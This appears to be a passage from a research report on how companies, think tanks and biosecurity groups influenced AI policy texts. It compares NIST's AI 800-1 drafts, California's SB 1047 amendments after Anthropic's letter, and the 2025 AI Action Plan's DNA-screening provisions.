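In the biology appendix of its January draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST first suggests that developers sort possible attackers by skill and resources and ask which obstacles a model would help each of them overcome. The appendix then covers testing, from large sets of exam-style questions to "uplift studies", in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The last part matches safeguards to how much legitimate use a capability has. A model that helps with literature reviews might need only basic identity checks and monitoring, while NIST would tightly restrict help with spreading a harmful agent.

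In both drafts, NIST suggests that developers filter their training data to remove examples that make misuse more likely, "such as biological sequence data". In the January appendix, it gives the narrower example of viral and toxin data and adds three caveats: a model may pick up the ability from other biology, a thief who steals the model could train it on the missing data, and the filter may get in the way of legitimate researchers. Comparing only the original sentence in the two drafts would miss these changes.

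The July draft contained nothing about screening DNA orders. In January, NIST, which also works on screening standards, encouraged developers to help improve screening. It also suggested that AI tools could attach a digitally signed certificate to each design, recording its origin and the user's intent, for DNA suppliers to check.

Other edits apply to every kind of misuse, including biological misuse, and most of them loosen the text:

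- In July, NIST wrote that if no available safeguard was enough, it might be appropriate to "not develop the model at all". In January, the strongest option in that passage was "delaying the development of the model".
- NIST had listed cancelling a deployment as an option alongside modifying or delaying it, and it dropped cancelling.
- It had asked each developer to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for every threat. In January it asked developers to match safeguards to expected capabilities and to consider their own "risk tolerances".

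NIST did keep a recommendation to adjust or halt development while the risk of someone stealing the model is too high.

Protein design models stayed out of scope. Protein designers have an obvious interest in this exclusion, but first-round comments can't have produced it, because the July draft already left out smaller, specialised models. The executive order's definition also leaves them out, since it covers only broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters.

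In its announcement, NIST gives usability and feedback as general reasons for revising the draft. More specifically, it says the biology appendix and a similar one on cyberattacks are meant to help people apply the guidelines in "high-priority public safety and national security domains". That sounds more like a government priority than a reply to a comment letter. NIST doesn't link the biology appendix to any commenter, and its list of key updates omits the looser wording on thresholds and cancellation.

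### Requests and results

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also published summaries of their requests. The Center's summary is in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and IAPS's is in *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*. The table compares their requests and SIIA's with the two drafts.

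| Who asked | Request | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Separate "predictable risks (e.g., drug development)" from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots | No such split | No such split |
| Center for Data Innovation | "Include an incident reporting mechanism" | Developers report incidents to databases | Kept, with added channels for public reports |
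| SIIA | Label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking | Each objective is "an aspirational outcome" | Each objective is "a target outcome" |
| SIIA | Allow for differences between models | Some practices may not suit every context | Developers may act in ways "appropriate and proportionate to the risks" |
| IAPS | Reorganise the seven objectives by "product lifecycle" | Seven objectives | The same seven in the same order, plus a lifecycle diagram |

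NIST turned down the request about drug development, the one that bears most directly on biology. The biology appendix does group capabilities, but by their balance of benefit and harm, which is a different distinction. The Center for Data Innovation also asked NIST to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, but neither the main text nor the biology appendix does so.

The July draft already included most of what the think tank wanted on incident reporting, so the think tank could fairly claim credit for, at most, the added channels for the public.

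SIIA's request for an "aspirational" label is harder to score. NIST removed the word, which SIIA had wanted it to use more. But NIST also added a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science, and that in those cases its advice may only help developers make progress. That is close to SIIA's point. NIST may have accepted the argument but disliked the word, or its own scientists may have wanted the caveat anyway.

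At least two comment letters may have influenced the lifecycle diagram. The Center for AI Policy wrote in its second-round comment, *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), that it was "pleased to see several changes aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timelines across the AI lifecycle. IAPS had also asked for a lifecycle approach. NIST might have included the diagram even if one of the two groups had not written. Its staff could also have found the idea without prompting, since NIST credits the diagram to a 2022 framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body.

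The Center for AI Policy claims only that its advice and the new text agree, but the AI Alliance writes that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". This is plausible, because NIST lists better support for developers of open models, the Alliance's main cause, among its key updates. NIST also lists a clearer emphasis on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine or a textbook. Open-model developers tend to like that standard because it doesn't count already public information against them.

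But the July draft already asked developers to compare a model's help with the other tools available to an attacker. NIST's citation for the clearer January wording is a 2024 report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the same government department. The Alliance may have pushed officials further in a direction they were already taking. Its claim would be easier to accept if NIST had named a recommendation taken from the letter.

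At least one change can't have come from a first-round comment. NIST advises developers to test models together with the software that biologists use, and it supports this with test results it published in November and December 2024, which no one commenting in September could have asked it to use. Why NIST loosened the wording "not develop the model at all" is harder to explain. A company that had asked for that change would have little reason to say so publicly, so the fact that none has claimed credit is poor evidence that nobody asked.

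### Other routes into the text

AI companies could affect the guidelines without writing a letter, through tests of their models. The institute and its British counterpart had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment, and found that the models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks when they could run code and use bioinformatics software. NIST also concluded, citing its reports on both models and OpenAI's own report on o1, that developers often learn little from testing models on easy biology questions, because the best models already match human experts on them.

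Whether this counts as influence depends on the definition. The text would probably have been different if the two companies had refused the tests, and cooperating took effort. But they may have had no view on what NIST should write about exam questions. They seem more like sources of evidence than lobbyists, although a company that supplies evidence has some control over which evidence exists.

The institute also consulted scientists separately, through a request for information on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, such as those that design proteins. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the request on 4 October 2024, less than a month after the first round of comments closed. It invited the views of people who build and use these models. NIST cites the request once in the biology appendix, in the passage that excludes such models. The replies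 therefore concerned a related subject, but anyone who answered could have recommended DNA screening or signed certificates, and officials writing the appendix that autumn could have used the idea. A researcher who read only the comments on AI 800-1 would miss the suggestion.

A presidential order is the strongest competing explanation for the appendix as a whole. On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing the institute to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. NIST cites the memorandum in the introduction to the January draft and notes that the memorandum's subtopics fall within the draft's scope. The institute would have had reason to expand the guidelines even if no one had commented on them.

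The appendix's 25 endnotes give some idea of what its writers had read. Fourteen cite government documents, five cite nonprofit research groups (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative), four cite OpenAI or Anthropic, one cites a paper on a biology benchmark, and one cites a blog post. None cites a comment letter, which proves little because agencies seldom cite letters in guidance of this kind. The endnotes do show that biosecurity specialists reached the text through their publications.

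The signed certificates are the clearest example. NIST attributes the idea to *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a 2024 report that Sarah Carter and others wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The citation is evidence that the idea came from the report, but not proof, because an official could have heard it elsewhere and then looked for something to cite. The idea appears as one optional suggestion, in a sentence that begins "This could include".

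Staff who had moved to the institute from a company or think tank could have brought its ideas with them. The opening pages of both drafts name the Commerce Secretary and the head of NIST but none of the people who wrote the text. Testing this explanation would take staff lists, career histories or interviews.

Small mistakes in the January draft give some evidence of how NIST produced it. The biology appendix refers to an earlier appendix by its July title, though NIST had since renamed it. It also calls one of the objectives "Plan for managing misuse risk", which isn't that objective's title in either published draft. A footnote warns that some cross-references may not match the main text. The appendix was probably a separate document that its writers began while the main text was still changing. This slightly weakens the idea that NIST wrote the appendix by working through the letters,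 though a separate team could have read them too.

### Influence before the July draft

Comparing the drafts shows that each change was made between 26 July 2024 and 15 January 2025, a period of less than six months. It can also rule out some claims, as it does for protein design models. But using the July draft as the baseline means attributing all of it to NIST, when outsiders had already contributed to it.

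NIST's July endnotes show some of this. NIST cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, to support its advice that developers list the main ways someone might misuse a model. It cited an IAPS paper for its advice on responding to misuse and a GovAI paper for its advice on giving outside researchers access to models. NIST later declined to reorganise the objectives as IAPS had asked, so IAPS would score as mostly unsuccessful on its comments alone, even though its earlier research may have had more effect than its letter. Schuett and colleagues mention that they had sent NIST comments on two related subjects earlier in 2024.

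Researchers could learn more from unpublished records than from comparing the drafts further. They could request the first-round letters, which NIST told commenters it could release, and the working versions of the biology appendix, with their dates. If a version from before late July exists, neither the comments nor the October memorandum can have been the reason NIST started writing the appendix. If the earliest version dates from November, either could have been the reason, and researchers would have to look in the letters for ideas that appear in the appendix and nowhere else.

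## California's SB 1047: a company's letter and the amendments that followed

NIST published two drafts of its guidelines but seldom explained individual changes. For SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, the public record also includes a company's dated list of the changes it wanted and an explanation from the senator who wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but a researcher can still trace changes in its wording almost line by line.

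Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and keep it from causing "critical harm". The first critical harm listed was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that leads to mass casualties.

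The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three co-sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill alongside its author.

### From the July text to the veto

Lawmakers had already amended the bill eight times by 3 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), and some of those changes came from inside the legislature. At an April hearing transcribed by CalMatters (2024), Wiener said he had agreed to one set of amendments after talking with the chair of the Judiciary Committee. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill "as proposed to be amended", and a new version appeared two days later. Committee members and their staff could therefore also be the source of any later change.

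On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied in Wiener. The company would not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. Its main argument was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. It therefore wanted the state to require companies to publish a protocol and be honest about it, and to hold them liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, but not to police its content beforehand.

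Others lobbied Wicks in the same weeks. On 6 August, NVCA (2024), the trade association for American venture capital investors, opposed the bill outright, telling her that it could "stifle innovation".

Wicks's committee passed the bill with Wiener's amendments on 15 August, and the new text appeared on 19 August. On 21 August, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill now seemed "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. Lawmakers amended the bill again on 22 August, and both houses had passed it by 29 August.

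### Sixteen requests

The table compares the 3 July text with the final text that the California Legislature sent to Newsom. The last two columns rely mainly on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund was one of the bill's sponsors, so his account gives a sponsor's position. The perjury entry also draws on Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. A dash means that neither source mentions anyone or gives a reason. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.

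| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Final text | Result | Others who raised it | Sponsor's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Penalties for any violation from 2026 | Most penalties on developers only after harm or imminent risk | Partly met | Unnamed stakeholders | Concerns about premature enforcement |
| Count a protocol's quality in judging "reasonable care" | A factor for proposed jury instructions | A factor for the court | Met | – | Helps decide whether a developer took care |
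| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Division issues guidance and updates thresholds | Division gone, main tasks moved to an existing agency | Partly met | Unnamed stakeholders | Institutional overhead |
| Drop uniform pricing | Public price lists for models and computing | No such duty | Met | Startups and larger companies | Unintended consequences |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Required | Refused | – | – |
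| Protect only whistleblowing about safety protocols | Also protects reports of dangerous models | Same | Refused | – | – |
| Require less exact testing plans | Specific tests, which others can replicate, set out before training | General procedure before training, replicable detail before release | Partly met | – | Testing is iterative |
| Allow outside testing before the formal assessment | Assessment before any use | Use for evaluation allowed first | Met | – | – |
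| Remove perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Statements of compliance | Met | AI companies | No new criminal liability |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No exclusion | No exclusion, but an exception for conflicts with federal contracts | Refused | – | – |
| Remove the catch-all for "other grave harms" | Included | Included | Refused | – | – |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it | Filed with the Division | Published, with a copy to the attorney general | Partly met | – | The Division no longer exists |
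| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors run their own reporting process | Developers run it for them, but the ban on retaliation stays | Partly met | – | – |
| Exempt fine-tuning below $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Computing threshold only | Computing threshold plus $10 million | Partly met | Open-source community, in general terms | Protect open-source developers |
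| Secure a dangerous model instead of deleting it | Courts may order deletion | No mention of deletion | Partly met | – | Closer to existing law |
| Report incidents within 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused | – | – |

Lawmakers met four of the sixteen requests in full and seven in part, and refused five, which fits Anthropic's description of the bill as halfway. These categories leave out some differences, however. For a model that had cost $500 million, Anthropic's formula would have exempted fine-tuning that cost up to $50 million, while the final text set the threshold at $10 million.

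The bill's enforcement provisions also changed in two directions. Under the July text, a court could issue an injunction (an order to do or stop something) only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text has no such condition. Calvin says ordinary California law already sets a high bar for injunctions, but Anthropic told Newsom that the power was "still a vector for overreach".

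Some amendments went against what Anthropic wanted or were unrelated to its letter. Yearly outside audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, and the state would have written binding rules for auditors. Anthropic then listed the audit arrangements among its remaining concerns. Someone else must have wanted these changes, and the co-sponsors are an obvious possibility, but Calvin doesn't say who proposed them.

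The comparison also covers two rounds of amendments. Calvin describes only the changes of 15 August, and his list leaves out the earlier audit date and the permission to use a model for evaluation before the formal assessment. Lawmakers may have added these two changes on 22 August, after Anthropic wrote its second letter. The 19 August version would show which round they belong to.

### How much Wiener's statement proves

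Anthropic's letter passes the first hoop test because the company sent it 23 days before the amendments. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August, the day Wiener amended the bill, urging him to veto it. Their letter comes close to failing the test because it can hardly have shaped the new text, though they may have complained privately before then. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker four days later, acknowledging the changes but still finding "substantial problems".

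Wiener's own words are the strongest evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments. The Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that he said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In a fuller statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Platformer, he said "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed" and that he believed he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

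Wiener's statement is close to smoking-gun evidence that the company influenced the amendments as a package, because he decided what to put in them, spoke within days, and named the company. But he did not say who had proposed which amendment. He also mentioned "many others", and he may have addressed the company's concerns with changes he would have made anyway.

Wiener also had reasons to credit Anthropic publicly. The company had offered conditional support and had not yet said whether the amendments satisfied it. Naming it might help win that support and would show wavering Assembly members that a leading AI developer could accept the bill. OpenAI was less useful to him. According to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he answered its objections that month by pointing out that it had not criticised any specific provision.

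Suppose there is a 90% chance that Wiener would have named Anthropic if its letter had changed the bill, and a 30% chance if he had made the changes for other reasons. The likelihood ratio would be 3. Both figures are guesses, but the ratio seems unlikely to come near the 40 given to the forwarded email in the earlier invented example, because a politician risks little by praising a company's ideas.

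A critic's account supports Wiener's. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes looked designed "to appease a couple of leading AI companies", and complained that they did little for universities and open-source developers. Wald and Wiener had opposite reasons for describing the amendments this way, which makes the point they agree on more believable, but Wald may have been judging only from the text and the press coverage.

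Calvin doesn't mention Anthropic in his overview. He credits conversations with industry, academic and open-source stakeholders, which suited a sponsor who wanted the bill to look widely acceptable. The two accounts are compatible, but a researcher who read only Calvin's would have no particular reason to look for Anthropic's letter.

### Attributing single clauses

It is hard to credit Anthropic alone with the removal of the uniform pricing and perjury provisions. Calvin attributes the pricing change to startups and larger companies, and Platformer reports that AI companies had warned loudly that the bill would send startup founders to jail. Wiener could probably have dropped both provisions without Anthropic's letter. The evidence supports a claim that the industry influenced both changes, with Anthropic as one member of a coalition.

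The idea behind the clause on reasonable care was already in the bill, although the clause looks more like Anthropic's work because the company explicitly asked for it. Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division would have proposed jury instructions that took account of the quality of a developer's protocol. An earlier list of factors, which lawmakers struck out on 3 July, included whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. The final clause has the same three adjectives in the same order, so its drafters almost certainly worked from the deleted wording. They also needed somewhere else to put these factors once they removed the Division from the bill. Anthropic may have persuaded Wiener to move them into the section on liability, but it didn't supply the text.

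Moving powers to the Government Operations Agency is a similar case. Anthropic named that agency in its letter, but this was not distinctive because the July bill had already placed the Division inside it. Anthropic also wanted the agency to be able to raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The final text let the agency update the threshold without specifying a direction.

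The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. The July text had no dollar figure for fine-tuning, Anthropic proposed one, and the same figure appeared three weeks later. However, someone else could have arrived at it, because it is a round number and a tenth of the $100 million threshold already in the bill. Calvin explains the change as protection for open-source developers, who often build on other companies' models. Meta, which releases its Llama models openly, had objected on behalf of open-source innovation. But its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, also called the bill "a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests that Meta put less effort than Anthropic into replacement wording. This is the clause where Anthropic's letter most plausibly determined a detail, though an email or an earlier letter containing the figure could overturn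 that judgement.

### The biological-weapons wording

The clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is word for word the same in the July and final texts. Changes to two passages around it affect which biological cases the bill would have covered.

In July, the bill counted harms that a model "caused or enabled". The final text has "caused or materially enabled", which protects a developer whose model made little difference to an attacker. The drafters could have taken "materially" from the bill itself, because the July text already contained "materially enable" in a neighbouring exclusion. Anthropic's letter used similar wording, proposing that a company share liability if a weak protocol "materially contributed" to a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence that the letter led to the change.

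The other change made the bill stricter. Both the July and final texts excluded harms from information that people could get elsewhere, but the final text narrowed the exclusion to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers, as an expert would, to help someone make and release a biological weapon. Under the July text, a developer might have argued that the papers were public. The final text would have made that defence much harder.

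Anthropic's requests on critical harm concerned military operations and the catch-all clause. It did not ask for this change, or for the seat that the amendments reserved for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons on the Board of Frontier Models, the body overseeing the agency's work. Calvin's organisation, a co-sponsor of the bill, had a reason to want both, and he used a biological example to explain the first. That makes its influence plausible, but Calvin doesn't say whose idea either change was, and a biosecurity specialist or a legislative lawyer could equally have spotted the gap. So Wiener's statement is good evidence of who influenced the amendments as a whole, but it doesn't help trace the two changes that matter most for biology.

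### SB 53 and a less visible trail

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

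Wiener's office said the working group's report heavily influenced the amendments, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. In CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the co-sponsor Encode said the governor's office helped shape the final changes. Both had something to gain from these statements, since crediting the governor's own experts made another veto more awkward for him, and reporting his office's involvement signalled that he might sign.

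Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53 (KQED, 2025). The bill's central duty, publishing a safety protocol, is also what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. But by 2025 the same idea was in the final text of SB 1047 and in the working group's recommendations, so the match is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the new bill. Newsom's simplest influence on the bill may have been that Wiener avoided provisions he expected the governor to veto again.

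The biological wording did change in SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly as a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 1047 had said only "mass casualties" and had not mentioned expert-level help, although Calvin had expressed much the same worry in the virology example.

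Neither Wiener's office nor Encode said in those statements who came up with the new phrase. A researcher could check whether it appears in the working group's report and find the first version of SB 53 that contains it. If the phrase entered with the final amendments, Encode's remark would suggest the governor's office as a possible source, and the researcher could then ask the people who negotiated those amendments.

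## The 2025 US AI Action Plan: thousands of comments and no draft

The California Legislature published every version of SB 1047, so a researcher could see what changed after a company's letter arrived. The White House collected thousands of comments before it released the AI Action Plan, but it published only the final version and did not reply to the commenters.

President Trump ordered the plan during his first week back in office and gave his advisers 180 days to produce it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published a request for information on 6 February 2025. Comments closed on 15 March, and the White House (2025) released more than 10,000 of them in April. The plan was published on 23 July.

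IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the plan. About 755 came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. More than 9,000 individuals sent most of the rest, and nearly all of them were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. The plan does not mention copyright, but it prioritises keeping "woke AI" out of government, which only a few organisations had raised. The administration plainly had its own agenda, so a match between a comment and the plan may reflect what officials already wanted. IAPP adds that the plan has no force of law, so the screening provision is only a recommendation to agencies. The government returned to the subject in a separate policy in 2026.

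Without a draft to compare against, text matching can be badly misleading. The comments from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, share an identical 19-word sentence that gives the government permission to reuse the comment "without attribution". Both groups presumably copied it from the same instructions, but software that looks for shared ten-word phrases would flag it as a match. Because commenters had agreed to be reused without credit, the absence of credits in the plan is also not evidence against a commenter's claim of influence.

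### Where the screening requirement came from

The plan's biosecurity section makes three recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policies. One would require every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research to use DNA and RNA suppliers with "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures". The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" by suppliers that they comply.

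In the center's comment, *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. OSTP had published the framework in April 2024 under Executive Order 14110. The order made federal funders of life sciences research require grantees to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that attested to following the framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and researchers and suppliers then began asking the center whether the framework still applied. The center wanted the administration to confirm that it did, extend the April compliance deadline by a couple of months, and consider asking for views on what guidance people needed.

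NTI's *Public Comment*, by Carter and Teran, called on the government to "bolster" the framework and commit to updating it every two years. Sarah Carter had also co-written the report that NIST credited for the idea of signed certificates.

| Text | Condition on federal research money | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Life sciences grantees must use suppliers that follow the framework | Suppliers attest to their own compliance |
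| Center for Health Security, March 2025 | Keep the framework | No request |
| NTI, March 2025 | Strengthen the framework | No request |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Renewed | Included |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | All institutions with federal research money must use suppliers that screen | Mechanisms to replace voluntary attestation |

The entries for Executive Order 14292 rely on Hopkins's guide to the plan. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) gives the order's title as "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". Trump signed the order on 5 May, seven weeks after comments closed and eleven weeks before the plan came out.

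Enforcement best distinguishes the possible sources, because the order included it and neither comment had asked for it. Suppose the chance of adding enforcement was 10% for a drafter working only from the two comments and 70% for one working from the order. The likelihood ratio would be 7 in favour of the order. Both percentages are guesses, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would favour the comments.

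The order is also a strong rival explanation for practical reasons. The same president had just signed it, so officials could repeat its contents without having to argue for them again. Its older parts also came from the government. Carter and Teran trace the 2024 framework to federal guidance from 2010 and 2023, and to voluntary commitments by the DNA synthesis industry. Even without any comments, a drafter could have assembled the whole provision from government files.

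The plan's wording is only weak evidence that the commenters influenced it. Carter and Teran wanted the United States to promote "robust nucleic acid synthesis screening" abroad, and the plan uses the phrase "robust nucleic acid sequence screening". The two phrases score 7 on the alignment scale used earlier, but anyone writing about the subject has to use "nucleic acid" and "screening". The only other word they share is "robust", which policy writers use constantly.

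The provision's scope matches neither comment nor the earlier requirement. Executive Order 14110 applied to agencies that fund life sciences research, while the plan covers institutions with federal funding for any "scientific research". The broader wording may be deliberate or just loose drafting.

None of this contradicts Hopkins. She called "the inclusion of this provision" one of the center's main recommendations, but did not say that the center had caused it. Whether the plan covered screening is a separate question from what it said about screening. Agencies already had the May order, so the plan's drafters could have left screening out of a document about AI. Both groups had given them a reason to include it by arguing that screening matters more as AI advances. The comments might have made that link clear to a drafter who thought of DNA orders as a matter for biologists.

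But Executive Order 14110 had already put screening into AI policy. The new plan's drafters called that order the start of "an onerous regulatory regime", yet kept the idea of screening. Other commenters also raised the danger, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), which warned that frontier models, the most capable ones, would probably be able to "synthesize deadly pathogens" within a few years.

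AI companies are also possible sources. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the commenters, and IAPP reported in March that several companies had posted their comments before the government released any. Commenters also read each other's work. Hopkins and colleagues cited Anthropic's 6 March recommendations on the need for more energy. They also cited a comment from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, on the shortage of people with expertise in both AI and fields such as biology. Before crediting the center with the inclusion of screening, a researcher would have to check whether AI companies or DNA suppliers had asked for it too. If they had, the researcher should attribute the influence to a coalition.

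### Data sharing, evaluations and genomes

The plan's biosecurity section also asks OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for DNA suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Of the plan's biosecurity provisions, this one has the weakest link to earlier government text. Hopkins names no order or memorandum as its source, and she says the 2024 framework did not fully address the problem that data sharing is meant to solve.

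The recommendation isn't in the center's March comment or NTI's either. Hopkins calls it one of the center's main recommendations "for the update to the forthcoming Framework", a separate process from the plan. OSTP was responsible for both, so a recommendation made for one could easily have reached the people working on the other. A researcher would need a dated copy of the recommendation to know whether it came before 23 July.

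The Hopkins center also preferred a different design from the plan's. It wanted NIST to designate an outside body to receive reports of suspicious orders, so that suppliers could not see each other's business. The plan gives the lead to OSTP and leaves the mechanism open. The center may still have supplied the idea, but the DNA synthesis companies that would have to share the data are equally plausible sources.

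The section's remaining recommendation is to build and update AI evaluations related to national security, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), security agencies and research institutions. The administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. The recommendation also appears word for word in the plan's section on frontier models and doesn't mention biology, so someone seems to have written it as general text and used it in both sections.

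Another recommendation in the frontier models section does cover biology. It is for CAISI to evaluate frontier models together with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Hopkins notes that this agrees with the press release announcing CAISI and resembles a provision in the October 2024 national security memorandum. The AI Safety Institute had also set up a government taskforce in November 2024 to test models for national security risks.

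The center's request stood out for its detail. Hopkins and colleagues wanted the institute to concentrate on a short list of capabilities that could lead to a mass-casualty event, build a standard set of tests for them and work towards biosecurity standards. The evaluation provisions include none of this. The overlap is mainly in work the government was already doing, and the evidence of influence would be stronger if the center's list had appeared.

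Hopkins's guide also shows how easily a researcher can count the same success more than once. She describes five of the plan's provisions as matching or relating to the center's main recommendations. The center's comment makes four recommendations, and three of the five provisions correspond to the one on evaluations.

Another recommendation in the plan would be a better place to look for a commenter's influence. It proposes exploring a programme to sequence the whole genomes of life on federal lands, partly to provide training data for AI models of biology. Hopkins did not claim credit for this idea. She worried that the data could include dangerous pathogens and questioned whether the government should make it openly available. Few people could have come up with the idea independently, so a comment in the published file proposing it would be much stronger evidence than any shared phrase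 about screening. The idea might still have come from an earlier government or scientific report.

### Scoring the commenters

The table below scores preference attainment for several commenters. A request gets 1 point if the plan includes the main thing the commenter asked for, 0.5 if it includes something weaker or more general, and 0 if it includes neither. The last column lists related government action that came before the plan. The requests from Amazon, Google and individuals come from IAPP's analysis.

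| Commenter | Request | In the plan | Points | Earlier government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Health Security | Biosecurity evaluations and standards | National security evaluations, no biosecurity standards | 0.5 | 2024 memorandum |
| Center for Health Security | Better data and computing | Both | 1 | Pilot programme since January 2024 |
| Center for Health Security | Keep the screening framework | Funding condition, with enforcement | 1 | Executive Order 14292 |
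| Center for Health Security | Training that combines AI and biology | General AI training | 0.5 | Two executive orders on skills, April 2025 |
| NTI | Strengthen the screening framework | Enforcement, but no two-year updates | 1 | Executive Order 14292 |
| NTI | Elevate the AI Safety Institute | Large role for CAISI | 1 | 2024 memorandum |
| NTI | Research on safeguards for biological AI tools and AI agents | Research on controlling AI in general | 0.5 | – |
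| NTI | Lead abroad on AI safety and DNA screening | Work with allies on screening | 0.5 | – |
| Amazon and Google | Retrain workers | Retraining for workers displaced by AI | 1 | Two executive orders on skills, April 2025 |
| Individuals | Protect copyrighted work | Nothing | 0 | – |

The center and NTI each get 3 points out of 4, or 75%. Amazon and Google get full marks, but on only one of their requests, so their score is weak evidence of how they did overall. The individuals get nothing, although they wrote most of the comments.

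The scores depend on judgement. A stricter scorer might give the center only half a point for screening, because the center asked the administration to keep the 2024 framework and the May order called for an update instead. That would reduce the center's score to 2.5 out of 4, or about 63%. NTI's point for the AI Safety Institute is generous, since the institute's successor no longer has "safety" in its name.

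The larger problem, which more careful scoring would not solve, is that all of the center's points and two of NTI's three are for things the government had already ordered or begun. A DNA supplier that wanted exactly what Executive Order 14292 required, but never wrote to anyone, would get full marks for screening, the same as the center and NTI.

The score can depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose NTI wanted a screening rule with a strictness of 80 on a 100-point scale, and the plan's rule is also at 80. In March 2025, with the framework's status in doubt, the policy might have stood at 40. The distance to NTI's position falls from 40 to 0, so the formula from earlier gives a score of 40. If the researcher starts from 22 July instead, after the May order had raised the policy to 80, the score is 0 − 0 = 0. The first score credits NTI with the whole 40-point rise, and the second leaves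 out any influence it had on the May order.

The comments may also understate what the groups wanted. The administration had just revoked the order behind the framework, so asking it to keep the framework may have seemed ambitious enough. Hopkins later welcomed the provision, including enforcement, but a score based on the center's March comment would count enforcement as something it didn't want or didn't care about.

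### What commenters gave officials to read

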